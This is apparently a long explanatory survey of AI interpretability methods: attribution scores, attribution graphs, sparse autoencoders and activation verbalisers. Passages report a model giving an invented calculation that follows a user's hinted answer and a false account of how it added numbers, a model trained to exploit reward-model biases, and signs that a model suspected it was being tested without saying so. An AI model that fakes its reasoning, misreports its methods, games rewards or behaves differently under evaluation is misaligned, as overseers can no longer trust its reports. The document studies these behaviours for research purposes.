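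The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. If the class of possible models is rich enough, then for any way the output might depend on one input near the applicant's actual value, and any attribution score, the class contains a model with both. Someone who sees only the score can't do better than guessing which of two behaviours the model has. In the worst case, the test's sensitivity (how reliably it detects a behaviour) and specificity (how reliably it rules one out) add up to no more than 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

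The proof assumes that the input can vary around its actual value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models includes ones that behave as specified within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption. Linear models don't, and the usual methods give the right answer for them.

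Bilodeau and colleagues also examined models other than the awkward ones their proof relies on, which training may never produce. They first considered very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. They showed that, under mild conditions on the baseline, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign for the direction of the model's response at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. They found the true answers by varying each input and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data such as credit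 applications, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

The results for tables are more worrying than those for images, because each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, and people who use attribution maps usually care about whole regions, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Still, the experiments cast doubt on a practice that Bilodeau and colleagues found in medical research. One team studying eligibility rules for cancer trials used Shapley values near zero to identify rules that made no difference to the results, but a value near zero does not establish that in general.

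### Different maps for the same output

Attributions can also change when the output does not. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) constructed inputs for which a model's output stayed the same while its attribution map changed arbitrarily. (Such maps can also look plausible when the network's weights are random.)

A gradient attribution can change sign while the output barely changes. Take f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The sine term never changes the output by more than 0.01, but the derivative is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between 11 and −9. Moving x from 0 to 0.00314 changes the output by about 0.003 and reverses the sign of the attribution. An image has thousands of pixels to adjust, so there are many ways to change the slopes while keeping the output fixed.

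*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this as evidence that attributions are underspecified. If an attribution were determined by the questions it is meant to answer, changing the input without changing those answers would not change the attribution. This argument seems right if the question is what the model relied on to recognise a dog. It is less convincing if the question is what the slope is at a point, because the slope did change.

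Attribution methods can also disagree about a single, unaltered input. Take the function x₁x₂² at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The gradients for x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 2, occlusion gives 1 and 1, integrated gradients gives ⅓ and ⅔, and the Shapley values are ½ and ½. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a similar case from Sundararajan and Najmi, who found it unclear whether SHAP or integrated gradients was correct.

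Two versions of Shapley values can give different results about whether a model uses an input. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 if an applicant has a job and 0 otherwise, and that half the applicants in its data have both a job and a guarantor while the other half have neither. Maya has both. The ordinary version, with a baseline of zeros, gives her job a score of 1 and her guarantor 0. The conditional version averages the model's output over applicants who share the known inputs. Learning that Maya has a guarantor then raises the expected output from ½ to 1, as does learning that she has a job, so each input gets a score of ¼. Merrick and Taly, and separately Janzing and colleagues, showed that this version can give large scores to completely irrelevant inputs. An auditor using it to look for discrimination could mistake a property that correlates with the output for one the model uses,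 as can also happen with a probe.

Correlated inputs also cause problems for rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If the inputs include height in both inches and centimetres, one model may rely on the first and an equally accurate model on the second. A faithful ranking has to put a different input first for each model, a stable one has to be the same for both, and a complete one can't leave the two inputs tied.

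### A precise answer to some question

The best defence of attribution is that the methods answer different questions, each defined in the table above, so their results can differ without contradiction, much as a town's mean and median income can differ without either being wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves support part of this defence. They prove that the gradient always correctly shows whether an output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input, a task on which complete and linear methods can fail.

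The defence works, but it makes attributions less useful than they look. Most applicants want to know what would happen if they found a guarantor, not what a guarantor adds on average over all the orders in which their details could have been switched on. The lender can find out by running the model again with that entry changed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach of defining the task first and then querying the model, though it can take many runs. In one of their examples, testing whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs if the test is to detect over 90 per cent of sensitive models with no false alarms.

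The questions in the table are all about how the output depends on the input, not about motivating reasons. Something can affect a choice without being a reason for it, as the position of the stockings affected which ones shoppers chose. An attribution can help rule out a proposed reason if the method and baseline suit the question. Inferring a reason from dependence requires some account of what happens between the input and the output.

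### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) offer such an account in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*. They draw on a mathematical theory of epistemic reasons, which are reasons to believe something, such as black clouds for believing it will rain. In this theory, a reason can favour several propositions with different strengths, and the strengths of combined reasons add up.

To apply the theory, they first choose a set of possible situations, such as 1,024 images with their labels. A neuron's reasons vector is the list of its activations in those situations. A proposition, such as "the image shows a 3", is the set of situations in which it is true. The vector updates an observer's beliefs by multiplying the probability of each situation by e to the power of the activation there, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The strength with which the neuron favours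 a proposition A is

½ log (odds of A after the update / odds of A before it)

For example, the third unit of the film-review classifier responds to slang. Its activation is 2 for both writers under 35 and 0 for both older writers. If all four reviews are equally probable at first, the odds that the writer is under 35 rise from 1 to (e² + e²)/(1 + 1) = e², so the unit favours "the writer is under 35" with strength ½ log e² = 1. The first unit, which responds to praise, has activations of 3 and 6 for the favourable reviews and 4 and 1 for the unfavourable ones. It favours "the review is favourable" with the same strength, because (e³ + e⁶)/(e⁴ + e) is also e².

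The classifier uses the first unit and multiplies the third by zero, so a measure that gives both units a reason of strength 1 cannot be measuring the classifier's motivating reasons. It does capture an epistemic reason, since an observer who saw the third activation would have a good reason to believe that the writer was young. But black clouds are an epistemic reason to expect rain even if nobody sees them, and such a reason becomes a motivating reason only when someone believes or does something in light of it.

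The strengths also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling the first unit's activations and halving the weights that the next layer gives them would raise the strength of its reason from 1 to 2 without changing any of the classifier's outputs. Hornischer and Leitgeb report that the axioms of their theory have essentially only one mathematical model. That is a good feature in a theory of how reasons combine, but it doesn't establish that a neuron's activation is a reason. The theory treats activations as reasons by definition, and this definition gives a reasons vector to every unit of every network.

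One study tested whether the neurons it identified affect a model's behaviour. It first found the units in a small language model that most strongly pushed it towards a positive or negative classification of film-review excerpts. Then, as the model classified 500 new excerpts, the study changed the five last-layer units that pushed most strongly towards the correct sentiment and set the five that pushed most strongly against it to their average values. This reversed 97.9 per cent of the correct positive classifications and 98.6 per cent of the correct negative ones.

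This is good evidence that these units can control the verdict, but weaker evidence about what they ordinarily do, because the changes were large. For positive verdicts, each of the five favouring units went from its activation a to m − 5a, where m is its average activation. A unit with an average of 1 and an activation of 2 would go to −9.

The method may be useful even if it doesn't find reasons. Hornischer and Leitgeb trained a digit classifier to have stronger "reasons" for the correct digit. It correctly classified 78.6 per cent of images with noise designed to fool it, compared with 69.9 per cent for a classifier trained without that goal.

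### Tracing the steps in between

Attribution graphs extend attribution from the input to the intermediate steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. They first trained a transcoder, a network that imitates some of the model's layers using 30 million learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the next word. They then removed the weak connections and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

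The score on each connection is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by its effective weight on the later feature. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains why these scores add up exactly. The method freezes everything nonlinear at the values it had on the given prompt, including the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. This leaves a linear model, for which attribution is straightforward.

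A graph can show structure that a single score per input leaves out. A network could implement Maya's first lender as x₁ + x₂ − h, where h is a hidden unit that computes x₁ + x₂ − 1 and turns negative results into zero. In Maya's case, the graph shows +1 from the job, +1 from the guarantor and −1 from h, which is active only when an applicant has both. That is close to the explanation she wanted. But the frozen model is accurate only near Maya's case. With h held active, the formula is x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ + x₂ − 1), which equals 1 for everybody, so the frozen model would approve someone with neither a job nor a guarantor.

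Lindsey and colleagues treat their attribution graphs as hypotheses and test them on the original model. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph for this prompt contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to Austin, and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

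In another case, a graph showed a shortcut that was missing from the model's written reasoning. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph showed a path from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 to 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. It showed no sign of a real calculation of the cosine. Suppressing the features on this path made 0.8 less likely. When the team changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 64, the model gave the right answer whatever the user suggested.

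This is a strong result because the last test requires no interpretation of features. Anyone can change the hint and see whether the answer changes with it. The graph was useful for suggesting the test, but Lindsey and colleagues say they already had a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor may not have. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to the hint, because the method takes attention patterns as given. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) presents a method that is meant to make such checks routine. It traces graphs for selected words in a model's written reasoning and looks for mismatches between the graphs and the reasoning.

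### How far to trust a graph

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. Other groups have since built their own versions of the method. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, reports that these versions reproduced many of the original findings.

More recent work has identified a problem with the transcoder itself. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature found in one layer can contribute directly to the output of all later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests this design on a small hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The network computes the two XORs in its first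 layer and combines them in its second. The transcoder reproduced the network's activations perfectly but used no features from the second layer, representing the first layer as producing the final answer directly.

Training encourages cross-layer transcoders to leave out steps that the model performs. It penalises each active feature, to keep explanations simple. Once a feature in the first layer is active, having it contribute to later layers adds little to the penalty, so skipping a step is penalised less than representing it. The paper also reports cases in real language models where cross-layer transcoders and ones confined to single layers support very different accounts of the same behaviour. In one, a model completes a phrase from a standard software licence. The cross-layer graph suggests that the model has memorised the text, while the other suggests that it combines memory with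 general knowledge of verb forms. Nobody knows which is right, because the model was not built by hand to use a known mechanism. Given the bias from training, a step's absence from a cross-layer graph is only weak evidence that the model skips it.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) raise a different limitation in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. An attribution graph shows how strongly one node influences another on a particular input, but not the function that connects them. In the lender's graph, the −1 from the hidden unit doesn't show that the unit switches off when an applicant has only a job. They propose splitting a model's weights into simple parts, instead of its activations, and have done this for a small language model with 67 million weights.

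A graph may also identify one group of neurons when others would have had the same effect. The interpretability company Goodfire used a graph to find 18 neurons related to *The Lion King* in a language model. Removing them changed the model's answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba", which was the answer to the riddle's first step. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied similar two-step questions in three smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons chosen for their effect on the answer. Giving the neurons the activations they had on the first step alone made the model favour that step's answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, there were two subsets with no neuron in common that could each produce the change on its own, so naming only one as the explanation would be incomplete.

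### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a good place to compare a graph with a model's own explanation, because Lindsey and colleagues could check what each feature responds to on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found two parallel paths that together produced the answer, 95. One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 led to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which led to one for sums near 92. The other path dealt only with the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

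The team then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph showed no sign of the carrying step. The researchers had traced the graph again for the conversation that included their question and found the same features.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the model's explanation of addition and its actual method to how models learn. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and nothing in training required those explanations to match whatever internal steps it had strengthened for adding.

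The case against the model's account is good but incomplete. The account is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. Some of the evidence for this step comes from intervention. The feature for this step was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal's 36th volume, 1995. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18. The evidence that the model did not carry the 1 is less direct. The graph shows no such step, but it leaves out some of the computation. The estimating path does provide another explanation of where the 9 in 95 came from.

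If the graph is right, the model's reply is at least partly false as a report of the steps it took to get 95. One could defend the reply as a justification instead. Someone asked how they know that 7 × 8 is 56 might say that 7 × 7 is 49 and 7 more makes 56, even if they had simply remembered it, and that would still be a good reason to believe the answer. But the model was asked how it got 95, and it described steps in the past tense, so its reply is more naturally read as a report.

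It is harder to decide whether the graph shows the model's real reasons. One reason to think it does is that the features, as the researchers interpret them, support the answer as well as cause it. If a sum is near 92 and ends in 5, then 95 is the sensible conclusion. The slang unit would not support an unfavourable verdict in this way, even if the film-review classifier gave it a weight of −2, because slang is not evidence that a writer disliked a film.

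A feature that helps produce the right answer, and whose content supports that answer, may be as close as attribution gets to a reason. The carried 1 stored in a pocket calculator also fits this description, yet few people would say that the calculator took the 1 into consideration. Someone who thinks that Claude 3.5 Haiku did take the last digits into consideration has to point to a further difference, such as the model's ability to use the same feature for sums, journal dates and tables of astronomical measurements. Whether that flexibility is enough depends on what it takes to have a reason, which a more detailed graph would not settle.

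## Does finding what activates a unit show what it represents?

Researchers or language models give the features in an attribution graph names, such as "sums ending in 5". For arithmetic, the researchers could check the names against all 10,000 sums. Nobody can run every possible text through a model, so most names are based on a small sample of inputs.

### How a unit gets its name

Researchers usually label a unit with a description of what the passages that activate it most have in common. To test the description, they give it to a language model along with new passages, and the model predicts which of them activate the unit. The description's score is the accuracy of these predictions. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this procedure for the neurons of GPT-2 in 2023, and other researchers later applied it to learned features.

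A good score shows that a description predicts the unit's activity, but another description may predict it equally well. The reviews that most activate the third unit of the film-review classifier all contain slang, and writers under 35 wrote all of them. "Slang" and "young writer" would get the same score on any reviews where the two go together. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that Bills and colleagues acknowledged that the score cannot distinguish what a unit does from something correlated with it. The labelling model is also hard to inspect, and *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) objects that using such a model makes the explanation a black box again.

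Some automatic labels are wrong, and others are too broad. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B that identified Italian subjects almost perfectly, scoring 0.989 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. When the team translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label was too broad because it fit the English results but not the French ones, and tests on English text alone could not have revealed this.

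### What a sparse autoencoder's training rewards

Single neurons are often hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that neuroscientists know this as mixed selectivity and value the flexibility it gives a brain, whereas interpretability researchers tend to see it as an obstacle. Sparse autoencoders are meant to get around it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the standard design as

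z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the model's activation vector, z lists how active each learned feature is, and ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, usually scaled to length 1. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. R(z) is a penalty on active features, often the sum of z, and α sets its weight. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest few entries of z.

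Neither term measures whether the features are meaningful, so that has to be found out after training. The penalty can even favour features that are harder to understand. To rebuild the first film review's vector, (3, 1, 2), a dictionary could use one feature along (3, 1, 0) for the opinions and another along (0, 0, 1) for the slang. Their activations would be √10 and 2, for a total penalty of about 5.16. A single feature along (3, 1, 2) would rebuild the vector just as well with an activation of √14, or about 3.74. If the dictionary has room and such reviews are common, training therefore favours one feature for "mostly favourable and written in slang" over two simpler features. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one feature for every training vector would rebuild each vector with a single active feature, without explaining any of them.

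### Reasoning backwards from an activation

Once a feature has the label "deception", it is tempting to conclude whenever it fires that the model is representing deception. Neuroscientists often argue in the same way, for example that an emotion was involved in a task because the amygdala was active. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, called this reverse inference. It is not deductively valid, because other processes may activate the same region, but it can still provide evidence. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. If D means that a text is deceptive and F that the feature fires, then

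P(D | F) = P(F | D) P(D) / [P(F | D) P(D) + P(F | not D) P(not D)]

Suppose the feature activates on 90 per cent of deceptive texts and 5 per cent of honest ones, and that 1 per cent of texts are deceptive. Of 10,000 texts, 100 are deceptive, and the feature activates on 90 of them. It also activates on 495 of the 9,900 honest texts. Only 90 of the 585 texts that activate the feature are therefore deceptive, or about 15 per cent. This is much more than 1 per cent, so the feature is informative, but someone who assumed that every text that activates it is deceptive would be wrong about 85 per cent of the time.

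If half of the texts were deceptive, as in many test sets, the same feature would be right 95 per cent of the time. Scores for automatic labels can mislead in the same way. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) scored labels on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. A label that fits 90 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second would be right for 92.5 per cent of these passages. But if only 1 per cent of ordinary passages activate the feature, about 85 per cent of the ordinary passages that fit the label would not activate it.

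Poldrack applied Bayes' rule to Broca's area, where reverse inference ought to work well because the region has long been associated with language. According to *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (2014), the probability that a task involved language, given activity in Broca's area, was 0.69. If the prior odds were even, language tasks would activate the area only about 2.2 times as often as other tasks.

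Even a feature that fired on all deceptive texts and no others might be responding to a persuasive style that liars happened to use in those texts. Henson (2006), in a companion paper to Poldrack's, describes a complementary strategy called forward inference, in which researchers use different patterns of brain activity to decide between competing theories. An interpretability researcher can do something similar by writing honest texts in a persuasive style and clumsy lies, so that the two interpretations predict different activations. This method can only test interpretations that someone has thought of.

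### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much the name given to a neuron can depend on the texts used to choose it. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at what activated individual neurons in its last layer. The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meanings of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages were about historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described characters taking something out of a pocket or bag. Each list alone would have suggested a clear but different name for the neuron.

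The team then asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how it had chosen the sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Most activating for a neuron | 80% |
| Most activating along a random direction | 82% |
| Drawn at random | 14% |

The annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four datasets. The result for random directions is stronger evidence against inferring what a unit represents from what activates it, because nobody thinks BERT has a concept for every direction in its activation space.

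Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region of that space, and nearby sentences tend to have similar meanings. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a topic, whether or not the direction means anything. The annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another found 23 patterns in 40 sets.

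BERT's directions can still be meaningful. The team examined pairs of a neuron and a common word, and in 1.9 per cent of them the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the neuron's whole range in all four datasets, far more often than chance would predict. But many of these words were ordinary ones such as "can" and "is", and a list of the ten most activating sentences would be unlikely to reveal such a trend. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Their experiment did not involve sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed partly because neurons are so hard to interpret. Still, it means that a coherent list of examples is weak evidence of what a learned feature represents too, and other researchers have obtained plausible labels for features from networks with random weights.

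### Do learned features beat plain probes?

If learned features match the concepts a model uses, a probe trained on a few well-chosen features should do better than one trained on raw activations, especially when training examples are few. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they trained a logistic probe on up to 128 features, those whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and compared it with five kinds of probe trained on the raw activations.

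They then imagined a practitioner who picks whichever probe does best on validation data. Adding the feature probes to the options changed the choice in 14 of the 113 tasks and slightly lowered average performance on the test data. It gave no meaningful gain when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, feature probes did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, such as when they were in another language.

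An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues had found a small advantage for feature probes, which the team could partly reproduce. When feature probes used every word of a text and ordinary probes used only the last, feature probes outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6 per cent of the datasets. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could also use every word.

One feature that did impress the team responded to ungrammatical sentences and seemed to conflict with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences and rejected a quarter of their labels. On the sentences with rejected labels, the feature agreed with the vote more often than a probe trained on the dataset did. The features were also convenient for spotting such errors, although the team later found that an ordinary probe could spot them too.

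These results are fairly weak evidence against the idea that sparse autoencoders recover a model's own concepts. As Kantamneni and colleagues say, even a perfect list of those concepts might give probes only a slight advantage. The 113 tasks also reflect categories that interest people, and the category of front-page headlines, for example, may be of little use to a model.

### Same data, different dictionaries

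A more direct test is to train the autoencoder twice. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a partner in the other and counted the pair as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a small model, Pythia 160M, the two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, they shared 30 per cent of 131,000. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each occurred in none of the others.

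Features found in only one run can still have good labels. One was labeled "definite articles and other words commonly used in formal and legal language", and the label scored 0.91. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A researcher with only one of these dictionaries would have had no reason to doubt the label or to suspect that the feature was missing from the other. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

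Gerasimov and colleagues later got more favourable results. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that a feature had a close match in about three quarters of the other runs on average. These autoencoders had fewer features than Paulo and Belrose's, and smaller autoencoders tend to share more features across runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group recurred in almost none. Removing unstable features barely changed how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations, even when the team removed four times as many of them as stable features. The labels of unstable features mentioned substrings of words more than three times as often as those of stable features.

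Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activation space in each run, but each run divided that region along different directions. The film-review classifier has a simple version of this ambiguity, because its first two activations can be described as praise and complaint or as their difference and their sum. Two dictionaries could cover the same plane without having a feature in common. For such features, the evidence supports a claim about the region, but not about what any one direction in it represents.

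### Could a list of features be complete?

Many researchers have hoped for a complete list of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose quote the aim to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might let someone check that the model will never lie. This plan assumes that everything a network represents corresponds to a direction in its activations, and that each of these directions has one meaning that people can understand. One could call this the strong feature hypothesis. If it is true, a long enough list of features would describe everything the model computes. The weak version says only that networks represent many things this way, and it has good support, including the direction for sentiment in GPT-2.

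The instability of dictionaries is some evidence against the strong version, though a better training method might find the right list. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a deeper objection when he attacked the assumption that computation requires representation. A system can behave according to a rule without storing that rule as a separate item. For instance, the film-review classifier lets praise cancel an equal amount of complaint because two of its weights are equal and opposite. None of its activations represents this rule, so a researcher could label every unit correctly and still leave it out.

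Dennett's point is hard to avoid because a program cannot store a rule for everything it does. If a chess program stores the rule for moving a knight, another part has to apply it. If that part needed its own stored rule, a further part would have to apply that one, and so on without end. At some level the program must be built to act correctly without a stored rule. Its reason for a particular move may not be stored either. A program that searches many moves ahead and picks the move with the best average result need not contain anything that represents "this protects the king", even if that is a fair summary of why the move is good.

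The strong hypothesis also fails if a network has directions that play a role in its computation but don't correspond to anything in the text. One example would be an internal counter that tracks how many times a step has run. Nobody could identify it from the passages that activate it most, because what it represents depends on the procedure it belongs to.

A defender can reply that the representations safety researchers care about are likely to be explicit, because a model that flexibly pursues a hidden goal in new situations may well need an internal state that stands for the goal. That is plausible, but it is a guess about how such a model would work. Bacteria reliably do things that help them reproduce without representing reproduction. Finding a feature for a hidden goal gives an auditor good reason to investigate further, but searching a million labelled features without finding one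 does not rule the goal out.

### Asking a model to describe the numbers

Since 2025, several groups have tried to skip the dictionary and train language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained models on about a million examples to answer questions about activations from their own base models, which included Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. This kind of training needs questions whose answers the researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. They used two copies of a model. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector h into a few short paragraphs z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average of

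‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. For three Claude models, the text preserved enough information to account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. Anthropic announced the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", and remarked that older tools such as sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves".

The descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The team then suspected, and found, training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In a separate test, AI agents had to work out why a model had odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. Researchers had trained it to exploit the known biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Agents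 with access to the descriptions could discover this without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoder features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not what connected them.

The descriptions also contain a great deal that is false. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four verbalisers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in their descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Yet a language model that saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. One source text said that the singer Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but offered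 "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". (Some unsupported claims may still be true of the activation, which can encode the model's guesses about what comes next.)

Šekrst and Geld explain why training allows this. The reconstructor needs a text that identifies the right vector, and a text can do that without being true. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to locate the vector. If so, the score would not fall if the part about the decision were deleted, or replaced with a false account whose wording moves the reconstruction no further from the original vector. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a case where reconstruction depended on a description's wording even though the description was false.

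Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims about the text harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score depends partly on whether claims are true. But the effect was noisy, and they tested only claims about the text, not claims about the model's thinking. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, and in Lek and colleagues' reruns on three open models, that rate rose as reconstruction improved.

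Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four. But the remaining two average to zero, so any guess of length 1 by the reconstructor has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no description. The team designed a training method that can reward such information, and false claims increased less under it.

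A fluent description therefore still needs interpretation, and it already contains some interpretation by the verbaliser. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the verbaliser to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. Its tendency to describe activations as thoughts comes at least partly from those summaries. A researcher can see which passages led to a sparse autoencoder's label and disagree with it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a verbaliser's description, or whether the verbaliser inferred something that the activation did not contain.

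Some evidence suggests that models that describe activations do not always rely on information specific to those activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, the descriptions seemed to add nothing to what the describing model could work out from the original text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) note a related problem for testing oracles in *Building Better Activation Oracles*: an oracle may recover the input text from the activations and answer from that. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also not reliable evidence that the activation lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what is present in an activation from what an oracle can put into words, and studies fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts.

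Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking them by other means. This advice is sensible when other means exist, as they did for the Russian answers, but it is harder to follow for their most striking result, which concerns whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. On seven of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested this suspicion in more than 5 per cent of transcripts although the model never voiced it. The suggestions became less common, or at least no more common, when the team made the tests more realistic. The team concedes that the model's true belief is unobservable, and Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that merely responded to an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would have changed in the same way. Of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing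 evaluations.

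## Why do the methods find structure in untrained networks?

To check whether a method gives convincing results when there is nothing to find, researchers can try it on a system that cannot have what the method is meant to detect. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested each of 8,064 voxels (small blocks of the scanned volume) for a difference in signal between the photographs and the periods of rest that alternated with them. Sixteen voxels passed at a threshold of p < 0.001, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

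A voxel with no real difference passes that threshold one time in a thousand, so about eight of the 8,064 should pass by chance. Neighbouring voxels share noise, so false positives tend to cluster. The team then applied two standard corrections. One limits the chance of any false positive in the whole scan, and the other the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. No voxel passed with either correction, even when the team relaxed the limit to 25 per cent.

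Bennett and colleagues reported in the journal version of the study that 74 per cent of the relevant brain-imaging articles in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and it changed how researchers think about these corrections, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*.

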